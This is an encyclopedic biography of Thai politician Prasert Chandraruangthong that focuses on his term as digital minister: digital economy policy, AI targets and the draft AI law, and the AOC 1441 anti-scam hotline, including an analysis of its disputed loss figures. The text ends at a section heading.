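# Prasert Chandraruangthong: Pheu Thai politician and Thailand's digital minister, 2023–2025

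## Who is Prasert Chandraruangthong, and how did he become digital minister?

Prasert Chandraruangthong (Thai: ประเสริฐ จันทรรวงทอง) is a Thai politician from the north-eastern province of Nakhon Ratchasima and a founding member of the Pheu Thai Party. From 1 September 2023 to 19 September 2025 he headed the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society (the DES Ministry), which handles government policy on online services, data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. For the last year of that period he was also a deputy prime minister. Earlier he was Deputy Minister of Transport, in 2012 and 2013, and secretary-general of Pheu Thai, from October 2020 until 2023. He has been Minister of Education since 30 March 2026.

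His surname has no settled English spelling. Thailand's Digital Government Development Agency uses Jantararuangtong in *Mr. Prasert Jantararuangtong, Deputy Prime Minister* (2025), while the U.S. Department of Commerce uses Chanthararuangthong in *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s Meeting with Thai Minister*. Newspapers have also printed Chantararuangthong and Chanruangthong. Thais go by their first names in public life, so most reports call him Prasert.

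### Three parties in one line

Pheu Thai is the third in a line of parties that began with Thai Rak Thai, founded by the telecommunications businessman Thaksin Shinawatra. Thaksin won the 2001 election and governed until the army overthrew him in 2006. A court dissolved Thai Rak Thai in 2007 over electoral fraud. Its politicians regrouped in the People's Power Party, which won the next election but was also dissolved in 2008. Pheu Thai then replaced it. Thaksin's sister Yingluck Shinawatra became prime minister for Pheu Thai in 2011, and his daughter Paetongtarn Shinawatra became party leader in October 2023.

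The dissolutions also led to bans on individual politicians. Phumtham Wechayachai, later a deputy prime minister, lost his political rights for five years because he had sat on Thai Rak Thai's executive, according to Thairath Online's *Profile of Phumtham, Key Player in Forming the Srettha 1 Government* (2023). He joined Pheu Thai only in 2012. Prasert cannot have been banned, because he won a seat for People's Power at the first election after the ban, and so he has belonged to all three parties without a break.

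### From Sikhio to parliament

Prasert was born on 1 April 1960 in Sikhio, a district of Nakhon Ratchasima. He went to primary school there and to secondary school in Bangkok. Thairath Online's *Biography of Prasert Chanruangrongthong* (2026) lists a bachelor's degree in economics and business administration from Kasetsart University and a master's in public administration from the National Institute of Development Administration. He started in politics on the provincial council and entered parliament in 2001 for Thai Rak Thai.

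Thailand elects two kinds of MP. A constituency MP is elected by one district, and a by-election follows if the seat falls vacant. A party-list MP comes from a party's ranked national list. Each party receives list seats based on its share of the vote, fills them from the top of its list down, and replaces anyone who leaves with the next name.

Sources disagree on how many terms Prasert has served as an MP. In March 2021 the Bangkok Post called him a five-time MP, which matches the five valid general elections between 2001 and 2019 (the Constitutional Court annulled those of 2006 and 2014). Thairath Online's 2026 biography credits him with six terms as an MP for Nakhon Ratchasima. Six is the correct total through the 2023 election, but he won his 2023 seat on the national list, so at most five of those terms were for the province. He won a seventh term in 2026, again on the list, where he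 ranked fifth. Thairath Online's *Prasert Resigns from Pheu Thai Party List MP Position* (2026) reported that he gave up that seat effective 1 July 2026.

### Eight months at the Transport Ministry

His first government job was as deputy transport minister under Yingluck, beginning in October 2012. *Thai King approves cabinet reshuffle list* (2012), published that week in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Nghệ An, reports that the king approved the reshuffle on 28 October and lists Prasert among the new deputy ministers. (The list also includes a different Prasert, Prasert Boonchaisuk, who became industry minister.) The new cabinet members took their oaths on 31 October, according to The Nation's *Yingluck leads new ministers in oath-taking ceremony before King* (2012). Thairath Online dates the job to 2011, but also places it in Yingluck's third cabinet, which she did not form until late October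 2012. Two other men were deputy transport ministers in her original cabinet of August 2011.

Much of what he announced in the post concerned his own region. Bangkok Post's *Ministry seeks nod for B64bn motorway* reports that he promised to send the cabinet a plan for a 196-kilometre, 64-billion-baht motorway between Bangkok and Nakhon Ratchasima, which he called a New Year's gift to the Northeast. Pheu Thai MPs in the province had been pressing for the road. People living near two of the planned exits opposed them, and one group wanted its exit moved a few kilometres along the bypass. Prasert replied that the state would have to expropriate land wherever the exits went. He said the ministry would try to limit the harm and promised another round of public hearings.

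He also spoke of plans for a second track on the north-eastern railway, a high-speed line for which Chinese and Japanese firms had submitted proposals, a better runway at Surin and an aircraft maintenance centre at Nakhon Ratchasima airport. He had little time to carry them out. Yingluck reshuffled her cabinet again on 30 June 2013, and another politician took his place. Bangkok Post's *Twelve new faces in fifth Yingluck cabinet lineup* had predicted that 12 members would lose their posts in the reshuffle. He had served eight months, always under a senior minister, Chadchart Sittipunt.

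### Secretary-general in opposition

The army seized power in May 2014. When elections resumed in 2019, Pheu Thai went into opposition, and in October 2020 its general assembly elected Prasert secretary-general, the official who runs the party's organisation. Five months later, Sattaburuth (2021) profiled him for the Bangkok Post in *Pheu Thai boss strives for modern look*. The vote had come during an upheaval in which the party replaced or sidelined veterans on its executive board and some members left in anger. Sattaburuth wrote that Prasert was no poster boy but avoided confrontation, could talk to all sides and had the trust of the party's key figures.

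Prasert said his priorities were modernising the party, keeping it united and taking the initiative in parliament. As an example of taking the initiative, he cited a vote on the referendum bill that March, when the opposition persuaded some government MPs to back a clause allowing citizens to petition for a referendum, subject to cabinet approval. The new board divided its work among ten panels, and a project named The Change Maker let younger politicians help shape policy. Supporters could become members for 100 baht a year or 2,000 baht for life, or take part in party activities through an app called Pheu Thai Family.

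He denied that he owed the job to Thaksin. People had portrayed him as the former prime minister's protégé, he told Sattaburuth, but "That's not the case." He said he had once worked for Thaksin and respected him, but that this had nothing to do with his election. The only evidence in the profile for or against his account is that senior party figures trusted him and that, as he acknowledged, former Thai Rak Thai members still helped to run the party.

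He was just as firm that Pheu Thai was not secondary to Move Forward, the younger and more outspoken progressive party also in opposition. His hopes for the next election rested on a change in the voting rules. In 2019 each voter had cast a single ballot, which counted both for a local candidate and towards the party's national total. That total determined how many seats each party should hold, and list seats went to parties that had won fewer constituencies than that number. Pheu Thai had won more constituencies than its total allowed, so it received no list seats, and even Phumtham, fourth on its list, missed out. Prasert said that with separate ballots for candidate and party, Pheu Thai had a promising chance of winning 200 or more seats.

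### The 2023 election and a place in the cabinet

Parliament did bring back the second ballot, but Pheu Thai won only 141 of the 500 seats in May 2023 and finished second, ten seats behind Move Forward. The two parties at first agreed to govern together. But under rules left over from military government, 250 appointed senators voted alongside the MPs to choose the prime minister, and conservative senators refused to endorse Move Forward's nominee, according to ABC News' *After the king's endorsement, Thailand has a new Cabinet*.

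Pheu Thai then withdrew from the agreement and began building its own coalition. In August its leaders told Move Forward that they needed the support of Palang Pracharath, a pro-military party. Move Forward declined to support Pheu Thai's candidate. On 22 August, the day Thaksin returned from years of self-imposed exile, parliament elected as prime minister Srettha Thavisin, a Pheu Thai nominee who had run the property developer Sansiri.

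Prasert's contribution to forming the government is hard to measure. Thairath Online's 2026 biography credits him, as secretary-general, with coordinating the effort. The outlet's profile of Phumtham describes Phumtham as the chief negotiator and reports that he called it the most difficult government formation of his life. The two accounts are compatible, but the profile was published within days of the new cabinet's appointment, so it is closer to events. Prasert was the party's senior organiser during the talks, and on 1 September 2023 he became Minister of Digital Economy and Society.

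The ministry Prasert took over had replaced the Ministry of Information and Communication Technology seven years earlier, in September 2016. Its responsibilities include the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), which drafts Thailand's rules on AI, an agency that promotes digital business, the weather service, the national statistics office, and the state's telecoms and postal companies. Under Prasert, the ministry followed a policy framework called the Growth Engine of Thailand. Other institutions hold several powers that matter online. An independent commission licenses mobile operators, the central bank supervises banks, and the police handle most criminal investigations. A digital minister therefore needs their cooperation to stop a fraudulent transfer or block a telephone number.

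Prasert was better prepared for that kind of work than for the technical side. He had spent over two decades in electoral politics and nearly three years managing a large and quarrelsome party. At the Transport Ministry he had dealt with cabinet approvals, public hearings and big construction budgets, and his degrees were in economics and administration. Thairath Online's biography mentions no work in telecommunications, software, data protection or cybersecurity before 2023, and he had never led a ministry. A Thai minister can draw on specialist agencies and a permanent secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant, for such knowledge, but Prasert himself was a generalist when he came to questions such as how to regulate AI or where the state should store its data.

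Prasert remained an MP for his first four months in office, which Thai law allows. On 7 January 2024 Phumtham announced that Prasert and two colleagues, Somsak Thepsuthin and Suriya Juangroongruangkit, would give up their list seats. According to The Nation's *Three Pheu Thai ministers to vacate House seats for waiting-list candidates* (2024), he said they were busy with ministerial work and wanted younger politicians to have a chance to serve in the House. He explained that the three had held list seats because Pheu Thai, which normally put likely ministers low on its list, had expected to win at least 50 list seats and had ranked them higher.

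Prasert resigned as an MP on 10 January, before Somsak and Suriya, according to Thai Newsroom's *Somsak, Suriya have not yet called it quits as Pheu Thai MPs* (2024). The next candidate on the party list took his seat, so there was no by-election. By then he was also a former secretary-general of the party. According to the same report, he commanded fewer MPs than Somsak and Suriya, who led their own faction. Much of the article relies on unnamed party sources, so its ranking of the three men is an impression rather than a count.

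### A new prime minister and a promotion

Srettha lasted less than a year as prime minister. In the spring of 2024 he gave a cabinet post to Pichit Chuenban, a lawyer who had gone to prison in 2008 for contempt of court. A group of senators petitioned the Constitutional Court, arguing that the appointment breached the constitution's ethical standards for ministers. Pichit resigned within weeks, but the case against Srettha continued, and on 14 August 2024 the court voted five to four to remove him from office. Under the Thai constitution, the whole cabinet loses office when the prime minister does, so Prasert needed a new appointment to stay, although the case did not concern him or the DES Ministry.

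Two days later the House of Representatives elected Paetongtarn to succeed Srettha. ABC News described her cabinet as substantially the same as his, with five deputy prime ministers keeping their jobs. The largest change was the removal of Palang Pracharath from the coalition. Prasert kept the digital portfolio and on 3 September 2024 also became a deputy prime minister, the only new one among the six.

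The new title extended his work beyond his own ministry. On 29 January 2025, for instance, he chaired the committee preparing the 2026 budget for digital government, according to the Digital Government Development Agency. This "integrated" budget covers programmes that run across several state agencies, so he was now also involved in planning other agencies' digital spending.

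## What did he set out to do for the digital economy and AI?

In autumn 2023, Prasert set out his programme for the DES Ministry, the Growth Engine of Thailand. It had three parts: competitiveness, safety and security, and human capital. It outlasted the change of prime minister in 2024. Prasert was still presenting it at a Huawei conference in May 2025, according to Tortermvasana (2025), in *Pledge to pursue regional AI hub status restated by ministry*.

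### The Growth Engine of Thailand

Most of the promises came under competitiveness. OpenGov Asia's *Driving Thailand’s Digital Economy*, a summary of the announcement, lists faster telecoms networks, wider use of 5G and a plan to make Thailand a regional hub for the undersea cables that carry internet traffic between countries. A National Digital ID would let people prove their identity online. The state would invest in digital start-ups alongside private investors, and a separate fund would help start-ups expand abroad. Prasert also proposed pooling government agencies' data. He wanted to run some official procedures through smart contracts, programs that apply a fixed rule automatically, so that individual officials would have less discretion.

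The other two parts, on safety and security and on human capital, were shorter. He promised a Cyber Alert Centre and action against online fraud, which was his most immediate concern. He also promised coding schools, digital classrooms and a Global Digital Talent Visa to ease the shortage of skilled workers.

Few of these promises came with a number or a date. Prasert was more specific in a Bangkok Post interview that autumn, summarised in The Thaiger's *Thailand’s digital economy ministry sparks ‘byte’-sized revolution for national growth*. He expected to finish a programme of internet access for remote and border areas within two years. After a shooting at the Siam Paragon shopping centre in Bangkok, he promised a system that could send a warning to every mobile phone in an area at once. He expected it to take six to 12 months and cost 200 million to 500 million baht. He also wanted a single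 "super-app" that would give people access to many agencies' services.

In the same interview he said digital technology would be Thailand's fifth driver of growth, alongside investment, exports, tourism and consumption. This does not work as accounting, because digital spending is already counted in the other four. A company that buys software is investing, and a household that pays for a streaming service is consuming. The argument makes more sense as a claim that better digital tools could help farmers, small firms and government offices produce more with what they have. Several of his promises fit that reading, but such productivity gains are spread across the whole economy and are hard to trace to one ministry.

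Srettha unveiled a "Thailand Vision" in February 2024. Prasert said the next day that the ministry was ready to carry it out through the same three parts, according to The Nation's *Prasert ready to help realise PM's vision of Thailand* (2024). He named semiconductor factories and a data centre among the investments the government hoped to draw, and said the ministry was working on legal changes to attract technology companies and specialists. That May he inspected a submarine cable station in Phetchaburi province, as OpenGov Asia's *Thailand’s Digital Future* (2024) reports. The visit is evidence that a project was under way, but little evidence that Thailand had become a regional hub.

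### Cloud First

The Cloud First policy made cloud computing the default for Thai state agencies. An agency would rent capacity from a provider and adjust the amount as its needs changed, instead of buying, housing and maintaining enough servers for its busiest day. Prasert hoped this would cut agencies' IT costs and prepare them to offer services online. In the version he described to the Bangkok Post in 2023, each ministry would set up its own cloud storage service. That would probably save less than one shared system, since every ministry would still have to plan for its own busiest day.

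Most of what is known about how the policy was carried out comes from Wisit Wisitsora-at, the ministry's permanent secretary. In Bangkok Post's *Thailand strives for digital competitiveness*, Wisit said the state budget included more projects under the policy, mainly to digitise agencies' back offices, and that around 200,000 of nearly one million state officials already worked without paper. An office can give up paper and still keep its own servers, so the number of paperless officials is a poor measure of Cloud First. Neither statement shows how many agencies moved to the cloud or how much money they saved.

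Prasert later described the work as unfinished. In December 2024 the ministry listed government cloud among the technologies it would focus on next, and in May 2025 he urged all agencies to complete their digital transformation by 2026. Private companies moved faster, and by the end of 2024 Google, Microsoft and Datamax had together invested more than 100 billion baht in AI and data centres, according to The Nation's *Thailand's digital economy booms amid surge in foreign investment* (2024). Their data centres could add to the cloud capacity available inside Thailand, but the companies' spending does not measure how much of that capacity the state uses.

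### Digital ID and the world ranking

Wisit also gave the most commonly cited figure for digital identity, 40 million users, or about three in five people in Thailand. He credited Tang Rat, a government app that keeps adding services and is the closest thing to the super-app Prasert had described. The figure may include people who signed in only once as well as those who use the app every week. In August 2026 ETDA was planning to extend digital ID beyond proving identity, so that it could also confirm a person's entitlements, qualifications or authority to sign, according to Spring News' *ETDA เปิดวิสัยทัศน์ปี 2570* (2026).

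Officials also wanted Thailand to reach the top 30 by 2026 in the World Digital Competitiveness Ranking, which the Swiss business school IMD publishes. In 2024 the country fell two places to 37th out of 67 economies. It fell eight places in technology, to 23rd, but rose one place in knowledge, to 40th, and one in future readiness, to 41st.

Some of the fall came from new indicators that IMD had added, and had little to do with the ministry's work that year. Thailand did badly on several of them, ranking 48th for secure internet servers and 39th for the number of AI policies passed into law. Wisit expected a better result the following year.

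### How large is the digital economy?

On 13 December 2024 Prasert announced the ministry's first published estimate of the digital economy. The ministry projected that it would reach 4.44 trillion baht in 2024, or 23.9% of GDP, and grow by 5.7%, against about 2.2% for the economy as a whole. The 5.7% growth rate was in chained volume measures, which exclude price changes, according to The Nation's *Thailand’s digital economy expands 5.7% in 2024* (2024).

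The ministry calculated its total as statisticians calculate GDP from spending, adding up household, company and government spending on digital goods and services, along with investment and foreign trade. Prasert credited the growth to the policies of Srettha's and Paetongtarn's governments. The breakdown only partly supports this claim. The ministry expected government consumption of digital products to rise by 11.4%, but Bangkok Post attributed this to faster release of budget money, and government investment was recovering from a fall the year before. Private digital consumption rose by 5.6%, and Wetang Phuengsap, acting head of the commission that advises on digital policy, stressed the role of private investment.

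Forecasts for 2025 then moved a good deal within a few months:

- In December 2024 the ministry expected growth of 2.6%.
- In late May 2025 Prasert told the Huawei conference that the digital economy would grow by 7.3%.
- By the middle of the year he expected the "broad" digital economy to grow by 6.2%, to 4.69 trillion baht, according to Thailand's Public Relations Department's *Digital Economy Is Driving Thailand’s Economic Growth* (2025).

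A broad measure usually counts digital activity throughout the economy, while a narrow one counts only the industries that make digital products. Prasert used the word "broad" for the 6.2% but not for the 7.3%, which he gave as the figure for the digital economy. The 4.69 trillion baht is so close to the 2024 total that it must rest on much the same spending-based count. If the 7.3% was also based on that count, he lowered his forecast by about one percentage point within weeks, as new American tariffs were worsening the outlook for Thai trade.

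The same government article cites a World Bank estimate that the digital economy makes up around 6% of Thai GDP, a quarter of the ministry's figure. The gap almost certainly comes from a narrower definition. Some of the other official numbers are harder to reconcile. The ministry valued digital exports at 44.6 billion baht in December 2024, while the mid-2025 article gives 860 billion baht for five months. The Nation also reported an estimate that the digital share of GDP could reach 30% by 2027 if growth continued at the same rate. With the digital economy growing at 5.7% a year and GDP at 2.2%, the share would reach about 26%. The figures suggest that digital spending was growing faster than the rest of the economy, but they don't separate the effect of Prasert's policies from that of private demand.

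### AI targets and the money behind them

AI was a small part of the 2023 programme, which included a promise of a master plan for its responsible use. It became a much bigger priority in April 2025, when the government re-established the National AI Committee with Paetongtarn as chair and Prasert as vice-chairman. Prasert argued that Thailand needed a clear strategy and its own large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) trained for Thai. He wanted the country to be using AI "in a tangible way" by the end of the year, according to The Nation's *Thailand establishes National AI Committee to boost competitiveness* (2025).

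At the committee's meeting on 1 May, Paetongtarn set out the general direction, which covered skills, infrastructure and the use of AI in industries such as medicine, farming and tourism. Prasert said Thailand would train 50,000 AI developers, 90,000 AI professionals and at least 10 million ordinary users within two years, according to *Government Aims to Develop Thailand into AI Regional Hub* (2025), published by Thailand's Public Relations Department.

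The two smaller targets were harder to meet, as together they required 70,000 specialists a year. A few months earlier, the ministry had estimated that Thailand was producing only 30,000 digital workers of all kinds a year, against a demand for 100,000. The higher education ministry, which trains engineers, had planned for 30,000 AI workers over three years.

How hard it would be to reach 10 million AI users depends on who counts as one, and estimates of AI use in Thailand vary widely. ThaiBiz Taiwan's *Thailand approves THB25bn plan to accelerate AI leadership* (2025) says more than 70% of Thais use AI in daily life, which would have made the target pointless. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute gives a far lower figure for generative AI, which produces text or images on request. It estimates that 12.4% of working-age Thais used it in early 2026, up from 9.1%, according to Xinhua's *Thailand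 launches state-backed AI access scheme after 1.3 mln sign-ups* (2026). That is roughly six million people. The world average was 17.8%, and Singapore's was 63.4%. In August 2026 Chaichanok Chidchob, then digital minister, opened a scheme to give up to five million people access to commercial AI tools, half the number in Prasert's target. The target date, May 2027, has not yet passed.

On 1 May Prasert said he expected at least 500 billion baht of investment in digital infrastructure, including data centres, computing systems and an open-source AI platform. The money would come from Thai and foreign investors, both public and private, so the government could not promise most of it. Eight weeks later Paetongtarn described a nearly identical amount, US$15.4 billion, as "committed".

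The public money was a twentieth of the larger sum. By early September 2025 the National AI Committee had endorsed a plan worth 25 billion baht over two fiscal years. It set aside 6 billion baht for training, 5 billion for centres of excellence in fields such as health and farming, and 2 billion for a national data bank. The training money averages about 600 baht for each person in the training targets, enough for a short online course but not for an engineer's education. The centres' detailed plans were due that September, the month Prasert left the ministry.

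### The UNESCO forum and a centre for AI governance

Prasert made his fullest statements on the ethics of AI around the third Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which UNESCO held in Bangkok from 24 to 27 June 2025. Announcing the event, he said Thailand could build AI that was "responsible, transparent and equitable". He pointed to two recent sets of Thai guidelines, one for executives and one for organisations using generative AI, according to Bangkok Post's *Ministers pledge to make Thailand an AI learning hub*.

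On 24 June he co-chaired a meeting of ministers and officials from more than 20 countries and proposed that Thailand host an AI Governance Practice Centre for the region. According to The Reporter Asia's *Thailand Proposes Regional AI Governance Hub at UNESCO Forum* (2025), the centre would exchange policies between countries, train regulators and developers, and promote ethical AI technology.

Paetongtarn announced the centre in her keynote speech the next day and discussed a wider range of risks than Prasert did. She warned that deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) could damage trust in democracy, and she called for clear regulation. She also acknowledged fears of job losses and said AI should support workers, not replace them.

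Prasert spoke mostly about the centre that day, according to The Nation's *Thailand unveils AI ethics centre, pledges major investment at UNESCO forum* (2025). He said it would share policy approaches, provide training and tackle deepfakes and automated scams. He hoped Thailand could become a model of responsible AI through "openness, self-assessment, and continuous learning". Both dangers he named involve people using AI to deceive others, a natural emphasis for a minister preoccupied with fraud. He did not discuss systems that make biased decisions or fail in ways their makers did not foresee, although ETDA was then drafting rules for such cases. He also promised that an expected cabinet reshuffle would not interrupt the government's AI plans.

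The centre took more than a year to appear. In late August 2026 ETDA was still preparing to turn its AI Governance Center into the new body. By 18 November it had done so, according to Post Today's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026). The article lists four tasks: writing guidelines and tools, monitoring risks and laws, training staff in public bodies and companies, and advising organisations. These tasks are useful but mainly domestic, and they don't include the exchange of policy between governments, which came first in Prasert's proposal.

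### The draft AI law

While Prasert was speaking about principles, ETDA was working on binding rules. Thailand had previously drafted AI legislation modelled on the European Union's, then paused work on it for about two years. On 2 May 2025 the agency presented new draft principles, which AustCham Thailand's *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes in detail. They took a risk-based approach, with stricter duties for systems that could do more harm. Regulators in each sector would decide which uses were prohibited or high-risk, instead of the law listing them, on the reasoning that they knew their own industries best. Companies supplying high-risk AI would have to manage its risks and report serious incidents, and organisations using it would have to keep it under human oversight. The authorities could order a company to stop offering a prohibited or high-risk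 system. If it refused, they could make an online platform remove the service or, through the DES Ministry, have internet providers block it.

ETDA's senior adviser, Sak Segkhoonthod, argued publicly for the draft. He said that Thailand, which had relied on guidelines until then, needed a law to manage the effects of AI. A law could also remove obstacles to new technology, such as transport rules that made no allowance for self-driving vehicles. Eighty organisations, including Google and Microsoft, commented on the draft, and The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance* reports general support for its balance between control and innovation. Some doubted that sector regulators were ready for the job, a serious objection because the whole design depended on them. ETDA hoped to take the draft to the cabinet by the end of July 2025.

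A year later it consulted the public again, this time on a fuller draft. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) dates the release to 2 July 2026, while Baker McKenzie (2026) gives 9 July. The new draft kept the risk-based approach but named some prohibited uses outright, including subliminal manipulation. Suppliers would be liable for damage even if they had not been negligent. The regulator would now have to go to court to suspend or block a service, and would first need the minister's approval for a suspension. Fines would range from 1 million to 5 million baht, small sums for a global technology company.

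The consultation closed on 14 August 2026. ETDA then had to revise the text and agree it with other agencies before the ministry could send it to the cabinet. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand’s Proposed AI Law* (2026) estimated that a law would take six to 24 months to come into force. On 20 October the cabinet reviewed 39 bills it had already approved. Bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ ‘ร่างกฎหมาย‘ 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026) names all five then with the Council of State, the government's legal drafting office, and none concerns AI. It names only some of the bills already in parliament, but an AI bill could hardly have got that far in the two months since the consultation. In mid-November, 14 months after Prasert left the ministry, ETDA was still promoting the law as a draft.

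## What did he do about online scams, and did it work?

Online fraud was the most urgent matter in the "safety and security" part of Prasert's 2023 programme. Much of it came from call-centre gangs in compounds just across the borders with Myanmar and Cambodia, who phone people in Thailand and often pose as officials. *The Responsibility of Banks in the Case of Online Financial Fraud* (Khanpruksa, 2025) describes a case in which a caller claiming to be from the Land Department persuaded a credit-card holder to install a fake app. The phone froze, and the gang took 120,000 baht in three cash advances. Other scammers offer jobs, investments or goods that do not exist.

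The gangs collect the money in mule accounts, which are bank accounts in other people's names, and move it quickly from one to the next. In April 2024 Prasert and senior police officers announced action against a company dealing in such accounts, which they linked to losses of at least a billion baht. The Thai government's press release on the action, *ดีอี* (2024), also reports arrests over an illegal gambling site that handled more than 5 billion baht a year.

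Early in his term, Prasert said that complaints had fallen from 800 to 580 a day during 2023, but that total losses had kept rising because scammers were choosing their targets more carefully (Bangkok Post, *Online fraud law sees incidents fall*). Complaints soon rose again. In *หลักนิติธรรมกับพระราชกำหนดมาตรการป้องกันและปราบปรามอาชญากรรมทางเทคโนโลยี (ฉบับที่ ๒) พ.ศ. ๒๕๖๘*, Utchin (อุชชิน), a vice-president of the Supreme Court, cites a national total of 402,542 online cases and 42.66 billion baht in losses from October 2023 to November 2024. That is about 940 cases and 100 million baht a day.

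### From the call to the police case

Prasert's main answer was AOC 1441, the telephone hotline that the ministry opened on 1 November 2023. Its legal basis was older. The previous government, under Prayut Chan-o-cha, had issued an emergency decree on technology crime that March. Before then, as Utchin explains, banks mostly froze an account only after the victim had made a police complaint, by which time the money could be several accounts away. The 2023 decree let victims go to their bank first, but they still had to deal with the bank and the police separately. The hotline joined the two in one call:

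1. The victim calls 1441, and staff take down the details of the transfer and of the account that received it.
2. Staff put the call through to the victim's bank, which checks the caller's identity.
3. The bank suspends the transaction and alerts every bank further down the chain, which must do the same.
4. The call returns to the hotline. Staff record the bank's case number and send the details to the police's online system, which issues a police case number.
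5. The victim receives a text message within 24 hours and must meet an investigator within seven days, at a police station of the victim's choice.

The decree sets out the third step, and the DES Ministry's *Anti Online Scam Operation Center (AOC1441)* describes the others. The hotline also takes requests from people who want their own bank accounts unfrozen.

Under the Office of the Council of State's *Emergency Decree on Measures for the Prevention and Suppression of Technological Crimes* (2023), the bank must lift the first freeze on an account unless police order a longer suspension within seven days of the complaint. A victim who waits until the seventh day to see the investigator may leave police almost no time to issue that order.

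In the hotline's first six days, banks froze 680 accounts, each within an hour of the call, according to The Nation's *Anti-online crime hotline flooded with 15,000 calls* (2023). By January 2024, Prasert was saying that freezing an account took ten minutes or less.

Other agencies made mule accounts harder to use. Bangkok Post (2024) reported that banks could now freeze all the accounts held under one name together, and that the telecoms regulator required anyone with more than six SIM cards to explain why. The 2023 decree had already made it a crime to lend an account for fraud, punishable by up to three years in prison, or two to five years for brokers.

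### Calls, accounts and cases

By the end of January 2024, the hotline had received 307,515 complaints and banks had frozen 39,918 accounts in response, according to The Nation's *New agency successfully recoups over 50% of funds lost to online scammers* (2024). Over the full first year, which ended in October 2024, the ministry counted 1,176,512 calls and 348,006 suspended accounts. Suspensions per 100 calls rose from 13 in the first three months to 30 over the year.

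This ratio is not a success rate, because many callers are not reporting a new fraud and one fraud can involve several accounts. A breakdown by victims' age in Pattaya Mail's *Digital Ministry cracks down on online crime, freezes over 340,000 accounts* adds up to 197,003 cases in the first year, or about six calls and 1.8 suspended accounts per case. If banks freeze every account a suspect holds, the ratio rises even when they save no more money.

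Suspensions also far outnumbered arrests. In the first quarter of 2025, the hotline's centre had 135,279 mule accounts suspended, while police arrested 869 account holders, according to The Nation's *Over 135,000 mule accounts suspended, 869 suspects arrested this year* (2025). That is about one arrest for every 156 suspended accounts. The account holders may also know little about the gangs that use their accounts.

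A better measure is the share of stolen money that banks freeze. Prasert said they froze 1.9 billion of the 3.4 billion baht lost in January 2024, or more than half, compared with 11% between March and September 2023. This is the strongest figure in the hotline's favour, although it covers only one month. Frozen money still has to be returned to its owners, although The Nation's headline uses the word "recoups". Police said they had frozen and returned money in 24% of cases since the 2023 decree, up from 2.4% before it, according to Bangkok Post's *Losses tally B6.76bn in past 70 days*.

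### Nineteen billion baht, lost or saved?

The best-known figure from the hotline's first year is 19 billion baht. The Public Relations Department's official English summary, *DE's 1441 hotline successfully suspends 340K+ suspicious online fraudulent accounts*, says that by suspending accounts the centre was "able to prevent approximately 19 billion baht in losses". But Bangkok Post's *Scams lead to B718m in losses*, which covered the same briefing, gave 19 billion baht as the damage victims had reported. It also described the 348,006 suspended accounts as Facebook accounts, which must be a mistake, because the hotline exists to freeze bank accounts and the article attributes only 26,804 cases to Facebook.

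The newspaper was almost certainly right about the 19 billion, though, and the official summary wrong. The age breakdown lists "damages" for each group that add up to 16.2 billion baht, most of the total. Prasert's figures from June 2025 also support this. According to Pattaya Mail's *Thai Minister reveals online crime statistics drop due to Cambodia border checkpoint*, he said that scams had cost 34.5 billion baht in the 13 months to March 2023, and that in the 13 months to March 2025 the hotline had helped prevent losses of 19.9 billion, "reducing damages by more than 42.14%". That percentage makes sense only if victims lost 19.9 billion in the second period.

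The ministry had made the same mistake in its entry for a United Nations technology prize, which the hotline won in 2025. The entry, ITU's *Anti Online Scam Operation Center*, claims 21.98 billion baht in prevented losses and 1.4 million reports. It dates these figures from November 2024 to January 2025, but the number of reports can only be a total since the launch in 2023.

An earlier claim probably rests on the same comparison. In late 2024 the ministry's inspector-general, Ekapong Rimcharone, said that the hotline had cut damage by 44% in its first year, which is about the fall from 34.5 billion baht to 19 billion. But the two sums aren't comparable, because the 19 billion covers only what people reported to the hotline. The 34.5 billion dates from before the hotline existed and must come from another source, presumably police complaints across the country. The national total that Utchin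 cites is more than twice the hotline figure. On that basis losses rose, from about 2.7 billion baht a month in 2022–23 to 3 billion in 2023–24.

Losses did fall later. Police recorded losses of 11.3 billion baht from October 2024 to February 2025, 3.3 billion (23%) less than in the same months a year earlier, according to Bangkok Post's *Digital Ministry's cyber blitz saves B3bn*. Both figures come from the same source. Police figures in Khanpruksa's article suggest that the improvement continued, with losses of about 78 million baht a day from 1 January to 3 July 2025, down from 100 million in the period Utchin covers.

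The number of cases hardly changed, at around 930 a day, so the average loss per case fell from about 106,000 to 84,000 baht. The drop could have come from faster freezes, a shift by criminals towards smaller scams, or the central bank's rules for mobile banking, which require a face scan for transfers above 50,000 baht. Khanpruksa credits those rules with almost ending thefts in which an app drains the victim's account. Scams that persuade people to make the transfer themselves still cost victims about 5 billion baht in the first quarter of 2025.

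### Cutting off the border towns

On 5 February 2025 Thailand cut electricity, fuel and internet connections from Mae Sot, in Tak province, to the Myanmar side of the border, where many scam gangs worked. Six weeks later Prasert reported 25,487 online crime cases since the cuts, compared with 31,159 in January, according to Khaosod English's *Thai Scam Cases Drop 20% But 10,000+ Scammers Still Active* (2025). He said cases had fallen by about 20% overall and call-centre fraud by 67%.

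If the dates are right, Prasert understated the drop, because he compared the 31 days of January with a later period of 41 days. The daily average fell by 38%, from 1,005 cases to 622. But the fall did not last. Police counted 170,385 cases between 1 January and 3 July. Outside the two periods he compared, there were 113,739 cases over 112 days, or 1,016 a day, slightly more than in January.

The effect of the cuts is also hard to isolate. Around the same time, Thailand and Myanmar jointly raided compounds and removed 5,251 people, and Thai police were acting against gangs on the Cambodian border. Some of the falls the government announced in March were based on comparing January and February 2025 with the same months of 2024, but more than half of the 2025 period came before the cuts. Police General Thatchai Pitaneelabutr, who presented the results with Prasert, estimated that more than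 10,000 people were still working for the gangs around Myawaddy, the Myanmar town opposite Mae Sot.

In June Prasert made a similar claim about Cambodia. He said complaints fell from about 1,300 a day to 900 on 8 June, the day after border restrictions took effect. That was a Sunday, when fewer people may file complaints, though he said the numbers stayed lower afterwards. He also said scam calls over mobile networks had "disappeared entirely". At about the same time, Khanpruksa described call-centre gangs as a continuing source of heavy losses.

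### The 2025 decree and who pays

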